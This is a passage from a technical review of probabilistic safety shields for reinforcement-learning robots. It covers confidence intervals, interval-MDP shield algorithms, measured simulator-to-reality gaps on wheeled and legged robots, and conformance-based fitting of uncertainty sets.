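where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution and τ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. The lower end is 0 if the outcome never occurred, and the upper end is 1 if it always did. At 95% confidence, 3 failures in 100 trials give an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, and 30 failures in 1,000 give one from 2.0% to 4.3%.

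If an action's true failure probability is q, the chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. When no failure has been seen, the interval includes every q for which this chance is at least τ/2, so its upper end is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). At 95% confidence, τ/2 is 0.025, and the upper end is 0.31 after 10 trials, 0.036 after 100 and 0.0037 after 1,000. With a risk limit of 1%, the shield blocks the action until it has been tried 368 times without a failure.

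The 1% limit on risk applies to the whole run, so a robot that uses the action repeatedly needs more data. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the robot can use the action twice and stay within the limit, but a third use would raise the worst-case risk to 1.1%. A robot that needs the action 100 times in a run would require about 36,700 trials without a failure.

The confidence also has to cover all the intervals together. For an overall confidence of 95% in a model with ψ transitions, the program divides the remaining 5% by ψ and uses the result as τ for each interval. The table gives the upper bound on the failure probability of an action that has never failed, at this overall confidence.

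| Trials without failure | 1 interval | 1,000 intervals | 253,125 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0105 | 0.0160 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| Trials needed to get below 1% | 368 | 1,055 | 1,605 |

In a model with 1,000 transitions, 1,000 perfect trials are no longer enough for the 1% limit. But the number of trials needed grows only logarithmically with τ, so covering a quarter of a million intervals takes little more than four times as many trials as covering one. The total increases more because every combination of state and action needs its own trials. The last column is for the grid with bombs, which has 225 cells and five actions, assuming any cell might follow any other. At 1,605 samples for each of its 1,125 combinations, the grid would need 1.8 million simulated steps.

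### Transitions that never appear in the data

A Clopper-Pearson interval can't show that a transition is impossible, however many samples there are. Even if an action has never led to a crash in the samples, the upper bound on its crash probability is always slightly above zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore consider two alternative assumptions.

The first assumption is that the designer knows which transitions are possible (the support), though not how likely they are. If driving on level ground can't lead directly to a fall, the model contains no interval for that transition, and ruling it out takes no trials.

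The second is that the designer knows the minimum probability of any possible transition. The program adds up the lower bounds of all the next states it has seen for an action. If the sum exceeds one minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another next state, so the program treats the list as complete. If the minimum is 1% and an action has always led to the same state, the last row of the table gives the number of samples required. Until then, the adversary may send the robot to states that it has never reached with that action.

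Either assumption could easily be wrong for a physical robot. If the designer sets the minimum at 1% and a motor cuts out once in 100,000 steps, the guarantee doesn't cover that failure, and the data probably won't reveal it.

### Tests in six simulated environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in three environments, with two variants of each, none of which involves a physical robot. In media streaming, the agent refills a data buffer at a slow or fast rate. In the other two environments, it moves around a grid or a maze.

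| Environment | Rule | Required probability | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | use the fast rate at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | keep a random danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Bomb grid | never step on a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Bomb grid, temporal rule | after a bomb, get to a medic in time | 99% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
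| Slippery Pacman | never meet the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates from samples, and two were robust, one with a known support and the other with a known minimum probability. They set the overall confidence to 95%, varied the number of samples for each state and action from 10 to 20,000, and repeated every training run with three random seeds.

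The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate numbers of samples it frequently missed the required probability. This can happen because an action that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of showing no failure in 10 trials, which makes its estimated failure probability zero. Both robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could construct them.

With few samples in slippery Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no policy could guarantee even a 50% chance of avoiding the ghost, so no shield existed. The shield that had to learn the support also needed a minimum number of samples to work. Where robust shields did exist at small sample sizes, they were much safer than required and earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities.

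The measured safety rates are less convincing than the proofs. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and by the formula above, even a run with no violations is compatible with a violation probability of 22%. Such a test can reveal a bad shield but can't confirm that a shield meets a 95% or 99% safety requirement. The samples came from the simulator in which the policies later ran, so the intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between the simulator and a real machine.

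### Interval shields without a budget

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, had already built a shield from an interval MDP. They learn the motion of a continuous system from data and widen the transition intervals to allow for learning error, random noise and the size of the grid cells. Their algorithm first allows every action. It computes the risk in each state, assuming that the policy always takes the most dangerous action still allowed. It then removes actions whose risk reaches the limit and repeats the calculation with the remaining actions.

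The result needs no memory of past risks, because every sequence of allowed actions from a certified state is safe enough. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it sound but overly conservative, as the robot with the two shortcuts shows. The algorithm keeps the second shortcut, which has a 3% risk, and must then calculate the first shortcut's risk as if the robot will also take the second. This raises the first shortcut's risk to 5.9%, so the shield blocks it even for a policy that would take the detour later. Reed and Lahijanian prove that their set of safe policies is maximal, but they apply the limit in every state separately. A budget that applies the limit to the whole run allows more policies.

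Their main test was a simulated Earth-observation satellite with six state variables, 51,450 grid states and a 5% limit. The shield guaranteed safety for the next two one-minute steps in 59.6% of the states, while in 20.4% no action had a guarantee. In 1,000 simulated flights with random actions, every satellite with the shield survived ten orbits and every one without it failed. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times rather than for two steps, the algorithm found no safe action in any state. They suspect that the six variables leave out too much, such as the direction the reaction wheels spin.

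Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, also look for sets of actions that are safe in any combination, but they maximise the number of allowed state-action pairs. In their example, a robot must reach a goal with a probability of at least 65%. It can make one fast move, which has an estimated 78% chance of success, or two medium-speed moves, each of which is more reliable. With a margin of 0.05 on each probability, the controller allows both options. With a margin of 0.1, it allows only the fast move, because the margin applies to both of the medium-speed moves.

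On four groups of benchmarks, their controllers kept between 67% and almost 100% of the available actions in states with a choice, compared with 24% to 50% for a single robust policy. Computation took about 3 seconds for a model with 113,036 states, using the faster of their two methods, but 43 minutes for a model with only 567 states.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a record of what an earlier policy did. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval MDP from such a record, assuming they know which transitions are possible. For each action, they compute the worst-case risk of taking it now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield allows the action if this risk is below a threshold.

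The shield ignores risks that the robot has already taken. With a threshold of 5%, it would allow both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 3% when the robot reaches it, even though the total risk would be 5.9%. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high confidence, each allowed action leaves a way to continue within the threshold, but this doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

Galesloot and colleagues' intervals are also wider because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives every estimate from N trials the same margin of √(ln(2/τ)/(2N)), even when the failure probability is close to zero. For an action that never failed in 1,000 trials, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4.3%, compared with 0.37% from Clopper and Pearson's method. Lowering the bound to 1% takes over 18,000 trials without a failure, compared with 368 for Clopper and Pearson's method. Galesloot and colleagues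 chose the inequality for its simplicity and mention that tighter intervals are possible.

They combined the shield with a learning method that changes the earlier policy only where the record contains enough data. This method normally relies on the earlier policy being safe, but here the shield also removes that policy's unsafe actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. In 1,000 runs on each of four simulated benchmarks, the shield improved average rewards most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, small datasets led to policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

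In some benchmarks, applying the shield to the earlier policy gave worse results with more data. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen the threshold, which was 20% in three of the four environments, to work with small datasets, where wide intervals exaggerate every risk. As the intervals narrowed, the shield allowed more of the risky actions. A designer who sets a lenient threshold to compensate for wide intervals therefore has to tighten it as they narrow.

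### Shields that learn during training

Sampling every action in every state is impractical outside a simulator, because the robot would have to repeat dangerous actions, such as driving at full speed towards a wall, a thousand times. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probabilities while the policy is training. They assume that the possible next states for each action are known, and they recompute the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield uses a risk threshold like the one for fixed datasets, set at 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action is below the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and those with a similar risk.

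When samples are collected during training rather than fixed beforehand, a robust shield blocks untried actions and so prevents the agent from collecting the data that could show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues get around this by taking a completely random action in 5% of the steps, whether or not the shield allows it, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training. They also tried an optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in the intervals and so allows almost every action at first.

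The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In one environment, a vehicle has to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well without falling in. Policies trained without a shield ended up unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9%, slightly below the 4.5% for a shield that used the true probabilities, but the reward was only 8.3 instead of 19.9. These results came from an interval-updating method with no statistical guarantee. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action below the limit.

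The limited lookahead can also miss risks. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent choose the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none at a lookahead of 100 steps.

In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the robust shield produced less safe policies than the optimistic one. With the standard settings, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, above the 5% limit. The agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, so the intervals along that route became narrow. Safer routes that it had rarely tried still had wide intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the aircraft on the familiar route.

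## A measured simulator gap on small wheeled robots and a quadruped

Engineers can measure how far a model departs from the real robot by giving both the same command from the same starting point and recording how far apart they end up. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames did this with a four-legged walking robot and with a small wheeled robot at the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that lets people program its robots remotely. They used the result to test finished controllers and did not compute a shield, but their method produces a disturbance set, which the safety game needs as input.

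### One model for two robots

Akella and colleagues model both robots as a unicycle. The model has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and its inputs are a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. In a time step Δt, the model robot moves a distance vΔt in the direction it faces and turns by ωΔt.

The real quadruped has many more state variables than its model, so two maps connect them. The map Mₓ keeps only the position and heading from the robot's full state. The map Mᵤ turns a speed and a turning rate into commands the robot can carry out. For the wheeled robot, Mᵤ passes the inputs on unchanged. For the quadruped, it is an existing walking controller that runs 1,000 times per second. The quadruped's model takes ten steps per second, so one model step corresponds to 100 steps of the walking controller.

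For a starting state x₀ and a model input û, the one-step error is

‖Mₓ(x_K) − f̂(Mₓ(x₀), û)‖

Here f̂ is the model and x_K is the robot's real state at the end of the model step, where K is 1 for the wheeled robot and 100 for the quadruped. The simulator gap is the largest value of this error over all starting states and inputs. It includes the effects of wheel slip, delays, and whatever Mₓ leaves out. Two quadruped states with the same position and heading may differ in which feet are on the ground, so the gap has to be large enough to cover the error from both.

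Nobody can test every state and input, so Akella and colleagues took random samples. They drove the robot to within 10 cm of a random point, gave it a random command and compared the model's first step with the robot's actual motion. The robot followed each command for one to two seconds, which took it somewhere else and made the next sample roughly independent. Their estimate of the gap is the largest error they saw. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) had already combined simulated tests of a walking robot with a bound on this kind of gap, to reduce testing on hardware.

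### From the largest error to a coverage guarantee

The largest error in a sample limits how often a new error can be larger. If exactly a share ε of all errors exceed some level, the probability that N independent samples all fall below that level is (1 − ε)ᴺ. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the coverage, meaning the probability that a new error is no larger than the largest one seen, is at least 1 − ε.

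The argument is the simplest case of a theorem from scenario optimization, a method that replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on N random ones. Suppose an engineer fits d numbers to the samples by solving a convex optimization problem with a unique solution. The probability that more than a share ε of new cases violate the fitted solution is then at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

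where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The sum is also the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N trials. With d = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains.

On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is 4.9%, Akella and colleagues have 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of one-step errors are no larger than this. They collected 1,800 more samples as a check, and fewer than 0.5% of the errors in the full set of 2,400 exceeded 0.198. For the quadruped they took only 100 samples, enough for 95% confidence that at least 97% of errors are within the measured gap.

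A single number can't distinguish an error in position from an error in heading, and 0.198 mixes metres with radians. Separate bounds for the two position variables and the heading would require fitting three numbers. By the formula, 600 samples would then support 99.5% coverage with only 58% confidence, and it would take about 1,260 samples to restore 95% confidence. Sets with a more flexible shape need even more data.

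The bound doesn't limit how large the uncovered errors can be. If the wheels lock up once in 1,000 steps and the robot spins around, the samples may well contain no such case, and the claim of 99.5% coverage is still correct.

### Tests in simulation and on hardware

The disturbance set D is a ball whose radius is the measured gap. At every step, Akella and colleagues draw a disturbance d uniformly at random from D and add it to the model's next state, so the model becomes x′ = f̂(x, û) + d.

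Akella and colleagues then looked for controllers that could steer this disturbed model to a goal within 200 steps without crashing. In random layouts, the wheeled robot had to avoid ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the quadruped had to avoid five fixed ones. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot and accepted one when the simulations supported a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, which takes about 300 runs without a failure. Trying ten candidates weakens this test, because each bad one has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten bad ones passes can reach about 40%. But they also ran the chosen controllers in 20,000 random simulated scenarios, and the 99% figure held.

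The controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the real wheeled robot and all 10 on the real quadruped, without tuning on hardware. This is good evidence that the controllers transfer, but there were too few runs to confirm a 99% success rate. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 40 in 40 with up to 7%. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives 31% for ten runs, because half of the 5% is assigned to the lower end.) Confirming 99% on hardware would take 299 runs without a failure.

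### One step and a whole run

The wheeled robot takes about 30 steps per second. At 99.5% coverage, one step in 200 may fall outside the disturbance set, or one every 6.6 seconds. A test run lasts up to 200 steps. If the errors in different steps are independent, the probability that all 200 stay inside the set is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. For the quadruped it is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a slippery patch of floor affects several steps in a row. Without that assumption, if coverage per step is 99.5%, the share of runs that stay entirely inside the set could be anywhere from zero to 99.5%.

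A shield's guarantee ends with the first disturbance outside D, but that disturbance doesn't have to cause a crash. An unusually large error is harmless in open space, which helps explain why all 50 hardware runs succeeded.

Engineers can get a guarantee for whole runs in two ways. The first is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 95% coverage of a 200-step run, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.025%, which takes about 12,000 samples instead of 600. The second is to treat each run as one sample and record only its largest error. The largest value from 59 independent runs covers 95% of new runs with 95% confidence, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on each other. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) similarly use conformal prediction to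 calibrate on whole trajectories. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) formally connects conformal prediction to the scenario bound.

Both remedies still require new steps or runs to come from the same distribution as the samples. In Akella and colleagues' data, every measured step began just after the robot had arrived at a random waypoint. A task policy that drives past obstacles at full speed will produce different combinations of state and input. Adding a shield changes the distribution again, because the robot spends more time at the edge of the safe set.

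The random disturbances in the simulated tests are also milder than those a shield must withstand, because independent random pushes largely cancel out. Over 200 steps, uniform draws from a three-dimensional ball typically add up to about six times its radius in any given direction, while an opponent who always pushes the same way reaches 200 times the radius. A real quadruped that pulls slightly to the left at every step is closer to the second case. A controller that passes Akella and colleagues' tests may therefore still fail in the safety game with the same set D.

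### Why one-step data need an extra assumption

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that no number of one-step samples can support a guarantee that holds with certainty for every plan. They consider a fixed sequence of commands that takes the robot through a state with no sample nearby. Two possible versions of the real robot can match the data equally well yet differ by any amount in how they behave in that state, so a tube certain to contain the motion of both would have to be infinitely wide. A finite tube that contains the motion of every robot consistent with the data therefore requires some assumption about the error between the samples.

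Akella and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing their bound to fail in a small share of cases. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the error changes gradually, with a Lipschitz constant L limiting how much it can change per unit of distance. If L is 2 per metre and a sample 5 cm away has an error of 0.03, the error here is at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.05, or 0.13.

Samples alone cannot prove that the constant is large enough, because the error might have a sharp peak between them. They can only show that it is too small. For example, if two exact measurements 5 cm apart have errors that differ by 0.2, a constant of 2 is too small. The constant therefore has to come from another source. Huang and colleagues' program does not certify a plan if the data contradict the constant or the plan leaves the region where the constant holds. In their experiments on two benchmark systems, tubes from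 other calibration methods sometimes stayed narrow even though the true motion had left them.

### Gaps that depend on the state and input

A single number for the gap has to fit the worst state and the worst command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace it with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), which gives each state variable its own bound for every state and input. They compute it as follows:

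1. Cover the state space with balls of radius r. From the centre of each ball, run the mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one step with every input on a finite list.
2. Choose a form for γ, such as a quadratic polynomial.
3. Find the coefficients that keep γ at or above the error at every sample while making its largest value as small as possible.
4. Add Lr to cover the states between the samples, where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the error and of γ.

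Sangeerth and colleagues call the result 100% correct because it involves no sampling probability. But they estimate the Lipschitz constants from data, so by Huang and colleagues' argument the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. The experiments also use a simulator as the "reality", so the bound doesn't cover the difference between that simulator and a physical robot.

One of their examples is a pendulum in the physics simulator PyBullet. Reducing r from 0.011 to 0.0056 lowered the largest margin for its angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.066 rad/s, and reducing r further to 0.0022 lowered that margin to 0.056 rad/s. At r = 0.0056, the added term Lr is 0.041 of the 0.066 rad/s, so most of the margin covers the space between samples rather than error observed in the simulator.

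Covering the state space with small balls takes many samples. At the finest setting, the pendulum's two state variables need roughly 40,000 states, or a million samples with 25 inputs each. The other example, a small wheeled TurtleBot, has three state variables and 441 inputs, and a full cover at the stated radius would take around 600 million states. Sangeerth and colleagues report only 7.3 hours of computing for the TurtleBot, so they presumably relied on an empty floor being the same everywhere.

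For these systems, a varying margin is on average only slightly smaller than a constant one. Over the pendulum's safe region, the published velocity margin ranges from 0.045 to 0.066 rad/s and averages 0.059, which is 11% below the constant that would cover the whole region. For the TurtleBot, the average margin is smaller than the constant by about 10% in position and 3% in heading. The published functions for the TurtleBot don't depend on its state and depend only slightly on its inputs.

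A polynomial of the wrong shape can make the margin larger than necessary. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, therefore use a neural network for γ, and also allow for inputs between the sampled ones. They tested it in the robot simulator Gazebo on a robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it drive sideways. The fitted margin was at most 0.11 m in one direction and 0.08 m in the other, but the Lipschitz terms add another 0.20 m to each. About 0.17 m of that, more than the fitted margin in either direction, comes from allowing the network's output to change by up to 10 per unit of distance. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half.

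The experiments show that ignoring the gap is dangerous. In each study, the researchers used SCOTS, the grid-based tool, to compute one controller for the plain model and another for the model with the gap. The controllers for the plain model steered the TurtleBot and the Mecanum robot into obstacles and let the pendulum leave its permitted region. The controllers that allowed for the gap succeeded, although the pendulum's safe region was smaller.

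### A simulator with random errors

The 2024 method's guarantee assumes that the simulator always gives the same next state for the same state and input, but detailed simulators often add random sensor noise and motor errors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the earlier TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, which didn't meet this assumption, and the robot collided 44 times.

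The new method repeats each simulated step 1,000 times and bounds the difference between the model and the average result. It then adds an allowance for the error in that average, using a limit on the variance and Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity is far from its mean. With the new margin, the TurtleBot had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.3% from that starting point.

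The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the expected trajectory, with a stated probability of 95.95%. If half of all runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average trajectory still goes safely down the middle. Chebyshev's inequality also applies to one state and input at a time, so extending it to a whole trajectory raises the same problem as Akella and colleagues' one-step bound. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's formulas, the listed variance limits would give a guarantee of only about 57%, and the listed Lipschitz constants would give a position margin of about 0.02 m instead of the published 0.112 m.

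### Margins larger than the controls

A robust shield can keep a robot safe only if the robot's controls can counteract the disturbances. The table compares the margins with the largest change the controls can cause in one step.

| System | Length of step | Largest effect of the controls | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium robot (Akella and colleagues) | 0.033 s | 0.0066 m and 0.10 rad | 0.198, position and heading combined |
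| Pendulum, velocity (Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024) | 0.005 s | 0.018 rad/s | 0.045–0.066 rad/s |
| TurtleBot, position (Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024) | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.063 m |
| Mecanum robot, position (Sangeerth and Jagtap) | 0.3 s | 0.30 m | up to 0.31 m |
| TurtleBot, position (Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026) | 0.01 s | 0.01 m | about 0.112 m |

In the Robotarium's 3.2 by 2 m arena, the opponent in the safety game could push the robot from the centre to the edge in six steps, or a fifth of a second, even with the robot driving against it at full speed. Eliminating unsafe states would therefore remove every state and leave no shield. The same happens with the pendulum and with both TurtleBot margins. For the Mecanum robot, the largest margin is just enough to cancel the drive.

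These margins are probably far larger than the typical error. Much of the Robotarium's 0.198 may come from heading, since a robot that is still turning the other way at full speed would miss its predicted heading by 0.21 rad in one step. If so, its position error must be much smaller, and separate bounds for position and heading would show this. Also, probably no controller could have passed the simulated tests if random jumps of this size had affected its position 30 times a second.

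No controller for the pendulum or the TurtleBot can be safe against the full published margins, yet SCOTS returned controllers for both. The three gap-function papers leave out the details of the controller computation, so it isn't clear which margin or step length SCOTS used. The successful simulations therefore support the general approach better than they support the particular guarantees.

### Testing the policy instead of the model

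Testing the policy's behaviour over whole runs, without a disturbance set, also avoids the per-step problem. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, do this for robots that already have a safe policy and receive updates trained in a simulator. "Lifetime" refers to an unlimited series of updates, not the length of a run.

Before a new policy acts in the real environment, the method estimates its safety cost from recorded runs of the old policy. Each recorded action's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy chooses an action 30% of the time and the old one 20%, the weight is 1.5. The weights multiply along a run. On average, the weighted costs equal the new policy's real cost, however poor the simulator is. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence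 bound on this cost is below a limit.

The risk of a mistake normally builds up over repeated tests, so Tangri and Calliess give each test a smaller share of a fixed error budget than the last. In the simplest version, the first test gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole budget. In their experiments, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the original policy was unsafe.

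This solves the per-step problem for a policy's average cost, but not for a shield. The method produces no disturbance set and doesn't determine whether a particular action is safe in a particular state. A limit on average cost also permits individual violations. One task gives a simulated running robot a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 m/s and limits the weighted total to 5, with later steps weighted less. Over a very long run the weights add up to 100, so a policy that breaks the speed limit in about 5% of its steps still counts as safe.

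The weights also depend on the length of a run. If each action is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight reaches 2.7 after 100 steps, the value at which Tangri and Calliess cap it. A cap that takes effect makes the new policy look safer than it is, so their proof assumes that the cap never takes effect. They can check this assumption because uncapped weights average 1. For the running robot, the capped weights averaged 0.80, so the assumption didn't hold. Keeping the weights small requires each new policy to stay close to the old one.

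Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks, with 20 training runs each, and the share of unsafe deployments stayed within the budget. The "real" environments were simulations with different settings. Each training run used between 0.8 and 9.6 million steps in these environments. At the Robotarium's rate of 30 steps per second, 9.6 million steps would take about 88 hours of driving. The guarantee requires the robot and its surroundings to stay the same throughout.

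## Fitting disturbance sets to recordings of an industrial robot

The margins measured on small wheeled robots were large partly because one number had to cover every kind of error. A fit can instead divide the error among its likely causes, such as motor torque, knocks and sensor noise, and bound each one separately. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) do this with a method called ConfID in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. ConfID leaves the nominal model unchanged and finds the smallest uncertainty sets with which the model can account for recordings of the real robot. They tested it on a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, and recordings of a KUKA KR300, a six-joint industrial arm.

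### Three conformance relations

A model conforms to a robot if the model and its uncertainty sets together cover the robot's behaviour. Lützow and colleagues define three versions of this and illustrate them with the pendulum. Its state consists of an angle θ and an angular velocity ω, and one time step Δt lasts 0.05 seconds:

θ′ = θ + Δt ω + w

ω′ = ω + Δt (τ − (g/l) sin θ)

y = θ + v

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the pendulum's length and τ is the motor torque, scaled to have units of angular acceleration. A knock w shifts the angle directly, y is the measured angle and v is sensor noise. The nominal model uses the planned torque and sets w and v to zero.

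- **Reachset conformance:** at each time step, the measured angle lies in the set of angles that the model can produce at that step.
- **Trace conformance:** a single run of the model matches the whole sequence of measured angles.
- **Simulation conformance:** a single run of the model matches the measured angles and also the pendulum's state at every step.

Suppose the pendulum hangs at rest and a knock moves it by an angle a to one side or the other. It has no velocity yet, so the model predicts the same angle for the next step. The set of possible angles is {−a, a} at both steps. A real pendulum that was at a and then at −a would satisfy reachset conformance, because each angle is in the set for its step, but not trace conformance, because no run of the model switches sides.

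Reachset conformance transfers simple safety properties of the outputs from the model to the real system. If the model can't reach an angle of 0.5 rad during a planned motion, the real pendulum can't either. Trace conformance also transfers rules about the outputs written in linear temporal logic, for example that the pendulum returns below 0.2 rad within ten steps of passing 0.4 rad. Simulation conformance also transfers properties of the state, such as a speed limit, even if speed isn't one of the outputs.

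A shield computed by a step-by-step game needs simulation conformance, because the shield chooses each action after observing the result of the last one. Suppose a controller measures the angle after the knock and moves the pendulum back by that amount. In the model, the pendulum ends up at 0. The real pendulum that switches sides ends up at −2a, further out than if the controller had done nothing. Reachset conformance held for the motion without the controller, but it doesn't guarantee that the model covers the motion once a controller reacts to measurements.

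Simulation conformance rules this out because it requires the model to reproduce every step from the state where that step began. ConfID therefore cuts each recording into single steps. Lützow and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces each step separately also reproduces the whole recording. The feedback refinement relations used in some grid-based shields are relations of the same kind.

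Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, argue that simulation relations can be too restrictive when a system has many state variables and only a few outputs matter. Reachset conformance leaves the engineer free to choose the model's internal structure. The paper includes computing invariant safe sets among the problems that need only reachability. For a shield, this claim holds if the output is the whole state and the model conforms over one step from every state, but these conditions amount to simulation conformance.

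Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that connecting subsystems in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop preserves reachset conformance. This result is compatible with the pendulum example only if the calculation for the pendulum with the controller treats the angles at the two steps as independent. The predicted set is then {−2a, 0, 2a}, which contains the real result, but the model no longer shows any benefit from the correction.

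### Zonotopes and scaling factors

ConfID describes uncertainty with zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₙ, called generators. It contains every point of the form

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ, with each λ between −1 and 1

In the plane, two generators at right angles give a rectangle, and a third, diagonal one turns it into a hexagon. Zonotopes suit robots because predicting a linear model's reachable set takes only two operations, and both take little computation even with many state variables. The computer applies a matrix to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by the matrix, and it adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators.

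The engineer chooses the directions of the generators in advance, as a template, and ConfID then finds a scaling factor for each generator. With the simplest template, the pendulum has five factors, one each for the initial angle, initial velocity, torque, knock and noise. Simulation conformance needs only the last three, because each step starts from a measured state. The torque and knock factors define the disturbance set D of the safety game, and the noise factor sets the size of the sensor noise.

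### The linear program

ConfID first runs the nominal model with the planned inputs and subtracts the result from the recording. It then searches for scaling factors α, together with particular errors β that account for the remaining deviations d:

minimise γα, subject to α ≥ 0 and, for every recording, d = Mβ and |β| ≤ Hα

The matrix M contains the effect of each error on the deviations in a linearised version of the model. The matrix H matches each error to the factor that limits it. Since everything is linear in α and β, standard software finds the best solution.

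For single steps of the pendulum, the solution can be found by hand. A deviation in angle can only come from a knock, a deviation in velocity only from torque, and a wrong reading only from noise. Each factor is therefore the largest error of its kind in the recordings.

The "real" pendulum in the simulated tests is 5% longer than the one in the model. At an angle of 0.3 rad, this changes its angular acceleration by 0.14 rad/s², and the torque can also be off by 0.1 rad/s². The torque factor has to be about 0.24 rad/s² to cover both. The planned torques go up to 1 rad/s², so the controls are stronger than the disturbance here, unlike with the published margins for the wheeled robots. The set is still pessimistic in one respect, because an opponent in the safety game could choose a new error at every step, while the real pendulum's length never changes.

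Under reachset or trace conformance, the same deviation can have several explanations. If the measured angle is 0.01 rad too large, the cause may be noise or an earlier knock. The program chooses between them by minimising γα. Each entry of γ measures how much one unit of a factor widens the predicted outputs, summed over all time steps of some sample runs. Noise widens each prediction only once, while the effects of knocks build up. Over ten steps, a unit of knock widens the pendulum's predictions about four times as much as a unit of noise, so the program favours noise when either could explain the deviation.

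That preference matters for a shield because the safety game uses the disturbances and usually assumes a known state. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024), the study that preceded ConfID, fitted a model to recordings of an automated car. The fit gave position measurement errors of up to 2.8 m but position disturbances of at most 0.03 m/s. If some of that measurement error was really motion, a game that used only the disturbances would overestimate how safe the car is.

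Placing the uncertainty where the errors arise also helps. In simulations of four systems, Lützow and Althoff compared fits that did this with fits that allowed only an error added to the output. The output-only fits predicted larger sets, with an objective value 1.88 times as high on average.

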